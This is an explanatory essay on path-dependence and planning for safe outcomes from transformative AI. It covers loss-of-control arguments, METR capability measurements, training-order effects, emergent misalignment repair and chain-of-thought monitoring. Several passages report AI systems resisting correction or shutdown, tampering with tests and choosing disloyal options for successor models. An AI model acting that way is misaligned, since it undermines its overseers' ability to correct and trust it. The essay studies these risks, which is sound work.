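# Path-dependence and planning for safe outcomes from transformative AI

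## Transformative AI, safe outcomes and the paths between them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One extremely capable system could meet this definition, and so could millions of modest ones that together did most of the world's office work. AI has not had effects on that scale so far, but several companies are trying to build systems that would. Researchers in computer science, economics, philosophy and public policy study how this could go well or badly, and how much the outcome depends on the order and manner in which AI is developed.

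Two other common terms describe AI by its abilities instead of its effects. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that outperforms people at most tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything, including research and persuasion. All such systems would depend on compute, the chips and processing power that developers use to train and run them. Researchers also use compute for experiments, so the amount a company owns limits how quickly it can find better methods.

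Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. This is difficult because developers do not program those aims directly. They reward some behaviour in training and hope that the system generalises as intended to situations that training did not cover. A coding agent rewarded when tests pass may learn to write good code or to tamper with the tests.

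Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for taking this risk seriously in a series of essays. Resources, freedom of action and continued operation are useful for many goals, so a superintelligent agent with the wrong goal would plausibly have a reason to seek them and to resist anyone who tried to correct it or shut it down. People can stop a weak system that behaves like this, but they might not be able to stop one whose abilities exceed theirs by more than an adult's exceed a child's. If the behaviour spread, humans could permanently lose control over civilisation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that many of the premises remain hotly contested, and Carlsmith claims only that the outcome is plausible.

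Developers can shape what a system is motivated to do or restrict what it is able to do. Carlsmith thinks restrictions work best on systems that fall short of superintelligence, and that for superintelligence people will probably also need a mature science of motivation. A safeguard that is adequate this year may therefore be inadequate later, and the time available to replace it depends on how fast capability grows. The extreme case is an intelligence explosion, in which AI capability grows rapidly because AI systems do the research that improves AI.

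### Outcomes, paths and plans

Arguments about AI often fail to distinguish between outcomes, paths and plans. An outcome is where things end up, a path is how they get there, and a plan is a path that somebody has chosen in advance, with a reason for each step.

Suppose some walkers set out one morning for a mountain hut. The outcomes that matter to them are sleeping in the hut or being stuck on the slope overnight. Their path is the ground they cover, including wrong turns. Their plan might be to cross the stream before noon, because meltwater makes it too deep by the afternoon, and then to take the ridge, because the forest track is longer and it gets dark at six. If they reach the stream at two o'clock, knowing these reasons lets them work out which part of the plan has failed and which part still holds, which they couldn't do with only a line on a map.

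Walkers may reach the hut without a plan, by luck or because every track leads there, so a safe arrival is poor evidence that anyone planned well. Walkers may also meet a storm despite a good plan. Two parties standing fifty metres apart at one o'clock may have very different prospects because only one of them crossed the stream in time.

AI's development path is the sequence of technical, commercial and political choices that leads to a given level of capability. Much writing about the future only describes possible paths. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described three. Progress might stall because improvement curves flatten or chips and energy run short. AI might continue to make work more efficient while people control its direction, so that a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. Or AI systems might take over improving AI entirely.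 Anthropic considers a stall unlikely and believes that it is on the second path.

A plan would also have to specify who does what to keep the world on one of these paths and off another. Anthropic came closer to this when it called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause work on the most capable models, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes. But this is only one step of a plan, and someone would still have to explain what a pause is for and what should happen before it ends.

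### Which outcomes count as safe

Carlsmith names two acceptable end states. "Victory" means people avoid loss of control and also gain the main benefits of superintelligent AI. "Costly non-failure" means they avoid loss of control but give up some of those benefits. A world that decided never to build superintelligence, and so waited decades longer for certain medical cures, would be a costly non-failure. The losses could be very large, in lives as well as money, but people in that world could still change their minds.

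These end states do not depend only on whether the alignment problem is solved. Carlsmith uses the term broadly, for the whole task of getting safe access to the benefits of superintelligence despite competition and careless actors. Solving the problem means building fully superintelligent agents and becoming able to use their main beneficial capabilities safely. Avoiding it means building no such agents and seeking similar benefits by other means. Handling it means using the agents only in restricted ways. Solving the problem brings victory. Avoiding or handling it might also bring victory if other means deliver the benefits; otherwise the result is costly non-failure.

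His standard for a solution is deliberately modest. He distinguishes it from permanent safety and from "complete alignment", which would make an AI system safe through its motives alone. New dangers could still arise after victory in this sense, so an "end state" is not necessarily final.

Writers disagree about whether an outcome is safe as long as people have not lost control to AI systems. Some also count it as failure if a small group of people uses AI to seize power, even though the AI could be perfectly aligned in the ordinary sense of doing what its users intend. This disagreement affects which paths look attractive. If a government gathered all advanced development into one closely guarded project, it might reduce the chance that a hurried competitor loses control of its systems, but it would also give whoever ran the project a tool that nobody else could match. Both sides agree that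 a safe outcome requires at least avoiding loss of control.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

One widely used measure of AI capability is the 50% time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to complete self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the professionals need. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which that chance is one half. It measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long an AI system can work unattended, and agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

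In May 2026 METR warned that its existing tasks could not give reliable readings above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published on 20 November, updated the results using much longer tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes the figures from the news site The Information. METR also tested work that calls for judgement by asking models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, Newsroom America, 2026). The newest models were nevertheless "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while models a year earlier had been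 clearly below it.

Performance on real work inside AI companies is much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. So agents have a roughly even chance of completing a task of a few hours at OpenAI, compared with a week-long task on METR's suite. Part of this gap probably arises because the people METR times start each task with little context, as a new hire would, and need longer than someone who knows the project.

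Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that agents can complete tasks with 80% reliability only up to about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes long at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give figures 33 and 41 times as long. Naam is persuasive about agents' present abilities, and it is a mistake to read METR's week as a week of ordinary professional work. His estimates are a weaker reason to expect little change, since OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

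How much AI contributes to AI research is harder to establish. The closest outside look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on its internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. They tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

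That figure is a share of the speed-up, not of the research. Taken at face value, the two numbers imply that Anthropic would be moving at around 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and at 1.9 times with it. Human researchers remain in charge and use the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures, guessing that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because one person's speed-up is not the same as the company's.

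The doubling is uncertain, and METR itself allows for a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Naam thinks that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. It seems reasonable to conclude that AI is speeding up AI research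 by an amount that matters, and to treat the factor of two as a rough estimate.

The companies' own safety thresholds give another, rougher indication. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, according to the system card quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

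None of this yet amounts to an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Growth accelerates only if the loop as a whole is strong enough. To use invented numbers, if a 10-point improvement leads to a 12-point one, and so on, the gains keep growing, but if it leads to an 8-point one, they shrink. METR's findings persuaded Davidson that AI supplies far more research labour than he had thought. They changed his view of the rest of the loop less, since a shortage of compute for experiments could still hold everything back. He thinks the loop may or may not prove strong enough. He adds that full automation of AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without an explosion, and that the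 world could not handle that.

Others are more alarmed. Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Mother Jones, which quotes him, reports that most people who share his fears think the extreme risks are still a few years away.

### Whether anyone can choose

It is uncertain whether the choices people make now change the odds of a safe outcome, and whether anyone can make those choices deliberately. Alignment might prove so easy that nearly every path ends well, or so hard that every path to superintelligence ends badly. In both cases, most choices along the way would make little difference. The choices might also matter enormously, but competition could leave no company or government free to make them.

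Carlsmith thinks the quality and amount of AI labour that goes into safety work, such as alignment research, monitoring and cybersecurity, is one of the most important influences on the outcome that people can control. His model of safety also allows for restraint. He is much more pessimistic about halting development if efforts at control fail, and sees no clear path to the mechanisms and political will that this would require.

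In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, while President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed. METR's researchers were at Anthropic at the time, gathering the data from which they concluded that the company had roughly doubled its pace.

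## What path-dependence is

A process is path-dependent if its later states depend on earlier events that could have gone differently. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s to explain how one product or standard can take over a market without being better than its rivals. If AI development is path-dependent, early choices can change the odds of a safe outcome; otherwise, a plan can at most change how soon the same outcome arrives.

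In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, the economic historian Paul David (2000) gives a stricter definition, based on how a process behaves in the long run. When some processes are run many times from the same starting point, with different accidents each time, the accidents average out and every run settles into the same long-run pattern. Mathematicians call such processes ergodic. David calls a process path-dependent if the accidents do not average out, so that the long-run odds depend on what has happened so far.

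Path-dependence is a narrower idea than the past causing the present. A marble in a round bowl comes to rest at the bottom wherever it started, so its final position is not path-dependent, even though every movement along the way has a cause. The final position of a marble on a ridge between two valleys is path-dependent, because a slight breeze can decide which valley it rolls into, and it will stay there long after the breeze has dropped.

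Path-dependence is also different from irreversibility. A step is irreversible if nobody can undo it. The tide destroys a sandcastle irreversibly, but the beach ends up flat whichever tower the children built first, so the outcome does not depend on the path.

Lock-in is a large and lasting reduction in the range of likely outcomes, though the outcomes that remain may be good. David describes it as entry into a trapping region, like one of the marble's valleys, which the process can leave only if something from outside pushes it out. Lock-in means the process is stuck, while path-dependence explains why it got stuck in this valley rather than the other one.

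An outcome is inevitable if every available path leads to it. A path-dependent outcome is not inevitable, although a more general outcome may be. For example, the marble on the ridge will certainly end up in a valley, but nobody can say which one.

### How early luck becomes a lasting lead

The simplest mathematical example is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Before the first draw, every long-run share of red between 0% and 100% is equally likely, so the expected share is 50%.

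If the first three draws are all red, which happens a quarter of the time (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4), the urn then holds four red balls and one blue. On the next draw, the share of red rises to 5/6 with probability 4/5 or falls to 4/6 with probability 1/5, which averages to 4/5, the current share. Later draws also leave the expected share unchanged, so the expected final share of red is now 80%. Blue still ends up with the majority in one case out of 16. The same three draws would matter much less later on. If the urn already held 50 balls of each colour, they would raise the expected share of red only from 50% to 51.5%.

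In this urn the colours normally share the final result, but stronger reinforcement removes that possibility. If the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of the number of its balls, one colour eventually takes every draw, and early luck largely decides which. With four red balls and one blue, red makes up 80% of the urn but has a 16/17, or 94%, chance of being drawn. Red's lead therefore tends to grow, which makes the next red draw even more likely. There is a 76% chance that blue is never drawn again, whereas in the original urn it is certain to be drawn again eventually.

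In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur found the same dynamics in competition between technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns to adoption. For example, manufacturers learn from experience, and users often benefit from having the same equipment as everyone else.

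The economic historian Douglas Puffert reproduces Arthur's basic example in *Path Dependence*. Adopters arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. One type of adopter initially values A at 10 and B at 8, and the other type has the opposite preference. Every ten adoptions of a technology raise its value to later adopters by 1. The two types arrive in random order with equal probability.

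At first everyone follows their own preference, so A's lead rises and falls as if decided by coin flips. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, its popularity outweighs the two-point preference for B, and both types choose A. Each further choice widens the gap, so B never recovers. With these numbers, it takes about 440 adoptions on average for either option to get that far ahead, but even a small lead before then makes winning more likely. A wins 62% of the time from a lead of five and 86% of the time from a lead of 15.

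An observer who knew everybody's preferences could predict that one technology would take over the market, but not which one. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the first version of this work, Arthur (1983) also concludes that once one technology has locked in, a small subsidy to the other has no effect, because the gap in value is already too wide and keeps growing.

All this depends on increasing returns. Some technologies have diminishing returns instead. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as builders use up the best dam sites. Adopters of such technologies tend to move towards whichever option is behind, and in Arthur's model the market then splits evenly, whatever order people arrive in. Even increasing returns do not guarantee a monopoly, since two technologies can coexist if the gains from experience run out early enough.

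### A keyboard and a reactor

The best-known historical case is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars, the metal arms that print the letters, jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, and Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jamming. Mechanics at Remington, the firearms maker that took over production, finished the layout.

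David (1985) points out in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that the technical reason for the QWERTY layout soon disappeared. Other designs avoided typebar clashes or had no typebars at all, and some used a keyboard whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. QWERTY's lead was also tiny, with not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s.

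Touch typing arrived late in that decade, and its teachers adapted it to the Remington keyboard from the beginning. Offices now had a reason to buy machines with the layout that trained typists knew, which gave typists more reason to learn it. Typists could not easily retrain, but rival manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY as an option.

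David also claimed that the industry had standardised on the wrong system. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists retrained on August Dvorak's keyboard layout, and their gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. This is the weakest part of his case. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, report that Dvorak himself, a lieutenant commander, supervised the Navy study, and that other studies found little or no advantage in his layout. Puffert gives two estimates of QWERTY's disadvantage that are more credible, one of 2% to 6% and one of about 10% from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman.

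The rest of David's account has held up better. Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's argument about typing instruction, and *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) uses probability tests to support the view that QWERTY was path-dependent. *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) finds that the layout was a highly efficient solution to the problems of its time. These findings are compatible, because a layout can suit its first users well, become the standard through a series of accidents and still be slightly worse than what people would choose today.

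Nuclear power is a higher-stakes example. Most civil reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. In a 1990 study, which Puffert summarises, the economist Robin Cowan traced their dominance to the Cold War. Engineers had developed the design for nuclear submarines, so it was the most readily available when demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear technology became politically valuable. Speed mattered more than finding the most efficient reactor. Engineers then learned from each light-water plant they built, which made the same design the sensible choice for the next one.

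People chose the design deliberately, for reasons that had little to do with cheap electricity, and it stayed in use after those reasons no longer applied. Path-dependence requires only that the early events could have gone differently, not that they were random or trivial.

Cowan also argued that other designs might have proved superior with as much development. This is plausible but very hard to test, because they never received it. Arthur raises the same difficulty about petrol and steam cars. If a technology improves through use, the winner's present superiority over the loser is poor evidence that it was the best choice at the start.

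### Whether markets correct their mistakes

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that history matters but doubt that it does much avoidable harm. In 1990 they published the original attack on the QWERTY story, and in 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, asked whether markets make errors that someone could have remedied. They distinguish three degrees of path-dependence:

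| Degree | What happens | Is it a remediable error? |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice persists and does no harm | No, there is nothing to correct |
| Second | The choice looks regrettable later, but nobody could have known this at the time | No, given what people knew |
| Third | A better outcome was known and achievable at an acceptable cost, and people failed to reach it | Yes |

They regard the first two as common and unremarkable. Only the third would show that a market had failed, and they find no proven case of it in private markets.

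Liebowitz and Margolis start from another of Arthur's examples. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 but gains 3. Every adopter therefore chooses A, although B would have been worth more after the first 30 adoptions. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that anyone who owned B would see a chance to profit. A hundred successive adopters of B would receive 1,885 units of value in total, compared with 1,495 from A. Discounts totalling about 63 units would be enough to win over the first 20, after which people would choose B without a discount.

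This much-debated example involves no path-dependence. Every adopter has the same preferences, so A wins whatever order they arrive in. The example shows that increasing returns can produce a bad outcome, but not that the outcome depends on accidents.

Liebowitz and Margolis cite the contest between video formats as evidence that markets correct themselves. Sony's Betamax had a two-year head start, but buyers switched to VHS because its larger cassette could record for longer. Laboratory experiments also support their view. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran experimental markets and found none in which people stuck with an inferior product. However, these markets did not involve rebuilding infrastructure such as a railway network, and the strongest evidence against self-correction comes from railways.

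British railways carried coal in very small wagons until the mid-20th century. Peter Scott's research, as Puffert describes it, found that larger wagons controlled by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But collieries owned many of the old wagons, regulations required the railways to carry them or pay heavy compensation, and the savings would have been small until most of the old wagons were gone. The switch to larger wagons came only after the government nationalised both coal and the railways. Even this may not be a proven third-degree case, because nobody has estimated what changing the regulations earlier would have cost.

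David's main reply is that the third degree is the wrong test. If everyone would gain from a change even after paying all its costs, rational people would normally make it, so the definition nearly guarantees that examples will be rare. The definition also leaves out the money people spend repairing or working around an earlier choice, when a different choice might have made that spending unnecessary.

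This seems right for anyone planning ahead. Liebowitz and Margolis make a good case that markets seldom stay with a product known to be much worse. But their second degree covers choices that people later regret because they committed before they knew enough. Calling such a choice efficient, given what people knew, is little comfort to those who live with it. It also leaves out the option of waiting or gathering more information first.

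The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that politics lacks many of the mechanisms that correct mistakes in markets. A firm with an inferior method loses money, but the failure of a bad law is less obvious, and citizens usually cannot switch to another government. Politicians have little reason to make sacrifices now for reforms whose benefits will come after the next election. Groups that gain power from a rule can use that power to defend it, and the designers of constitutions often deliberately make them hard to amend.

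Liebowitz and Margolis concede that bad arrangements may last a long time where a state or an army controls what people produce, because those who would gain from change cannot sign an enforceable contract to buy out the rulers. Market evidence is therefore a weak guide to government decisions, including many about AI. Liebowitz and Margolis add, however, that lock-in is not universal even in law, since American states did not simply copy the first version of the rules on limited liability companies.

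### Early control and eventual arrival

In 1980 the philosopher of technology David Collingridge described a dilemma that follows from path-dependence. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not yet know its effects. By the time they know the effects, industries and habits have formed around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Similarly, the first draws from a Pólya urn have the greatest influence but happen when the least information is available.

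Railway gauges, the distances between the rails, are a clear example of path-dependence. Many early builders served only local traffic and did not foresee that their lines would join up, so they saw little disadvantage in choosing a different gauge from their neighbours. Spain still has its own gauge, and Puffert gives an estimate of $5 billion for converting it. Collingridge advised relying less on forecasting and favouring technologies and decisions that people can correct later. This helps only if errors show up while people can still correct them, which some choices about AI might not allow.

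Some writers think efforts to control technology make little difference because technologies arrive whatever anyone decides. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this view through the literature on AI. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared in 1983 that a radical transformation through superintelligent machines was inevitable, and later added that the rewards were so large that people would stop at nothing to be first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but argues that a successor always takes over, so overall progress keeps accelerating. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more cautious, considering such a transformation likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible.

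Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is the most careful version of the general claim. It holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This would count against the possibility of never building superintelligence while other research continued. The conjecture does not specify when or in what order capabilities arrive, what form they take or who controls them. It is compatible with a 50-year delay and with reliable safeguards being developed first.

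The typewriter fits both views. By David's count, Sholes was the 52nd person to invent it, so somebody would almost certainly have produced one without him. But that person might have arranged the keys differently.

Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also make it more likely. Fisher and Severini argue that people who think transformative AI is inevitable feel pressure to develop it first, which makes the belief partly self-fulfilling. David saw the same possibility in the typewriter market, where a keyboard could become the standard simply because buyers expected it to.

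## Which choices in AI development are hard to reverse

The QWERTY layout outlived its technical purpose because typists, teachers and manufacturers had all adapted to it. People adapt to choices about AI in the same way. After a developer decides what to train a model on, what kind of model to build and whether to publish it, investors pay for data centres to run it and governments write rules for the resulting industry. Companies can undo some of these choices within weeks, but others are permanent.

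### What a model learns, and when

Developers train a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection. Fine-tuning on smaller sets of examples then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Every stage adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so the model's character could depend on the order of the stages and on accidents during them.

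*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger, 2022) describes two extremes. If path-dependence is high, small changes in training produce models that behave differently in situations that training did not cover. For instance, a willingness to accept correction might keep a habit of deceiving people from developing, or the reverse, depending on which comes first. If path-dependence is low, later training erases early structures and every run ends with much the same model.

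High and low path-dependence each have advantages for safety. High path-dependence makes a safety check halfway through training more reliable, because the properties it finds are likely to last. But two companies following nearly the same recipe might then end up with one safe model and one dangerous one. With low path-dependence, their models would turn out alike, but a good result halfway through would be weak evidence that the finished model is safe. Hebbar and Hubinger took no position on which extreme is closer to reality. One commenter on their post was ready to bet that current designs had almost no path-dependence, because results replicate so well. Another thought that it varies between training methods, in which case developers could choose how much they want.

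Later work confirms that ordinary pretraining is fairly insensitive to chance differences between runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the starting weights. The results were largely stable, with some exceptions. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 snapshots of models in training. The models had three designs and ranged from 14 million to 12 billion weights, but all went through the same phases of behavior. Three simple measures, such as how common a word is, explained up to 98% of the variation in how the models predicted words.

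However, a process can reach the same outcome despite random variation and still be changed by deliberate intervention. Nearly every marble dropped into a landscape might roll into the same valley, but someone could still carry one over the ridge. How well a model predicts ordinary words is also a poor test of whether it is honest or accepts correction.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether developers can deliberately shape a model's behavior through what it reads about AI in training. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. For one model, about 1% of the training data consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well under pressure. The researchers then posed thousands of dilemmas with one aligned and one misaligned option, such as whether an AI designing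 its successor should make it loyal to the developers or to itself. The model trained with the synthetic documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on ordinary text. When both models had been fine-tuned identically and were instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rates were 9% and 34%.

Documents about misbehaving AI had much less effect, raising the rate from 45% to only 51%. After fine-tuning, the model trained on them was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues could do only one run of each kind, and they measured choices between two written options rather than actions. They also did not use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, although leading companies now use it heavily.

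### Differences that tests miss

Developers usually judge a model by its test results, which may not reveal differences in how it was trained. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained model with about one billion weights. They trained each one on 500 million tokens from a single source, such as ordinary web pages or safety text (harmful scenarios with critiques of unsafe answers). After identical fine-tuning, all six scored within about one point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability.

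The copies diverged in the next stage, which trained them to prefer better answers to worse ones and was not aimed at safety. The web copy's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32 percentage points, and the safety copy's fell by 24. When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning to teach the copies to find greatest common divisors, both learned the task equally well, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 17 points and the safety copy's by six.

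They also gave two copies the same safety text and the same web text in opposite orders. Averaged over three tests, refusals fell by about 21 points when the safety text came last and by about 36 when it came first. The later text therefore had more influence, whereas in Arthur's model early adoptions have the most.

The order of training data can affect the final model, even one with a single weight. Suppose text A pulls the weight towards 0, text B pulls it towards 10, and each training step moves it a tenth of the way to that text's target. Starting from 5, training on A and then B takes the weight to 4.5 and then 5.05. Training on B and then A takes it to 5.5 and then 4.95. The weight ends up slightly closer to the target of whichever text came last.

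*Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) applies the general version of this calculation to real language models. In simplified notation, the difference between the two final sets of weights is approximately η²(B′a − A′b), where η is the step size, a and b are the gradients of the error on each text (training moves the weights against them), and A′ and B′ describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. In the example, η is 0.1, a is 5, b is −5, and A′ and B′ are both 1, which gives 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, the gap between 5.05 and 4.95.

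Squaring a small step size makes the effect of one swap very small, but the effect is detectable. Given two models and the two texts, Sweeney's method identified which model had read them in which order 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. His runs were very short, and the trace faded with further training. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found a related trace in a model's internal activity. After the model was fine-tuned on six sets of material in turn, simple probes could tell material in the first set from material in the last with about 85% accuracy. A trace like this shows that training history survives in the model, but it need not affect the model's behavior.

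The effect on refusals also depended heavily on scale. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, the safety text's advantage was about nine points when the model had previously been trained on 49 billion tokens, but only about half a point after four trillion, because the same 500 million tokens were then a much smaller share of its training data. The copy trained on the safety text also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than better judgement about harm.

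### Repairing a model

If recent training affects a model's behavior most, correcting a model should take fairly little additional training. Tice and colleagues found this for their synthetic documents. Spreading the documents throughout training produced a misalignment rate of 13% after fine-tuning, while adding them only in a last stage of one billion tokens produced 15%. A developer who had neglected alignment earlier could therefore get most of the benefit without retraining the model from scratch.

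Evidence on whether repair is complete comes mostly from work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tried to produce the effect in 12 open models, with two random seeds each. The effect was statistically significant with both seeds in two models and with only one seed in three more. The split results are weak evidence that chance decides whether a model becomes misaligned, because those three models moved in the same direction with both seeds. In five of the seven runs that went wrong, stopping training sooner would have avoided the problem while keeping at least 90% of the skill being taught.

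OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes repairing such models with further fine-tuning on correct examples. In one case, an internal feature linked to the misbehaviour weakened but did not return to its original level. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), repair seemed almost immediate, although the study cautions that superficial features of the training text can affect conclusions about how permanent the damage is. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) gave damaged models 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models then looked almost perfectly aligned in standard tests, but still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time in contexts resembling the original bad training. Even at that low rate, a widely used system could produce many such answers, and the standard tests would not have revealed the problem to its developer.

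*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that models tend to drift back towards what they learned in pretraining, and that this tendency is stronger in larger models and in those pretrained on more data. This is a reason to expect problems learned in pretraining to become harder to fix as models and their training datasets grow.

Two further processes could make a model's early habits last. In reinforcement learning, the model's own behaviour produces the examples it learns from, so a habit that is rewarded early becomes more likely to appear, and be rewarded, again. Misbehaviour can also pass to a new model trained on an old one's outputs, according to research that Schreiber and Goldstein cite. A company that used each model to help train the next might then have to correct several generations of models instead of one.

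### Chips and the ideas that suit them

The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds partly because it suits the available chips and software, and not only on its merits. Neural networks benefited in this way from graphics processing units (GPUs). Manufacturers had developed GPUs for video games, which, like neural networks, need huge numbers of simple calculations done at once. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained on two GPUs, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and research money followed.

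Nearly all large language models use a design called the Transformer, which suits GPUs unusually well. According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a design that trains efficiently on existing chips attracts better tools, larger experiments and more investment, which make it still more attractive. Eventually its dominance can seem inevitable. The essay adds that none of this proves any alternative superior, which is as hard to test here as it was with the nuclear reactors Cowan studied.

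Choices about AI hardware are hard to reverse because chips, software and expertise would have to be replaced together. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) quotes Hooker's warning that specialised hardware makes it "increasingly costly to stray off of the beaten path". It suggests that the industry could neglect approaches such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing it token by token. Software makes switching harder because developers have built their tools around one manufacturer, Nvidia. *Toward a Universal GPU Instruction Set Architecture* (2026) calls Nvidia's dominance in software a single point of failure for the world's computing infrastructure.

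AI hardware has become more varied. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) compares several commercial chips that differ substantially from ordinary GPUs. One design, which originated at the start-up Groq and is now part of Nvidia's range, stores a model's weights on the processor itself, so a model with 70 billion weights has to be spread over hundreds of chips. But these chips are for running trained generative models, so they reduce the industry's dependence on GPUs more than its dependence on the Transformer.

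It is also unclear how much the Transformer's dominance matters for safety. Michaelov and colleagues compared it with two rival designs and found that all three learned to predict words in much the same way. A different dominant design might have changed the cost of AI more than its behavior. Investment could entrench other technical choices with clearer consequences for safety, such as building agents that act on their own instead of tools that answer questions.

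### Whether models keep reasoning in readable text

Many current models work through a problem in ordinary language before they answer. Developers adopted this method mainly because it improves results, but it also lets people or other AI systems check the intermediate steps for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at several AI companies and research institutes, calls this an opportunity for safety that could easily disappear.

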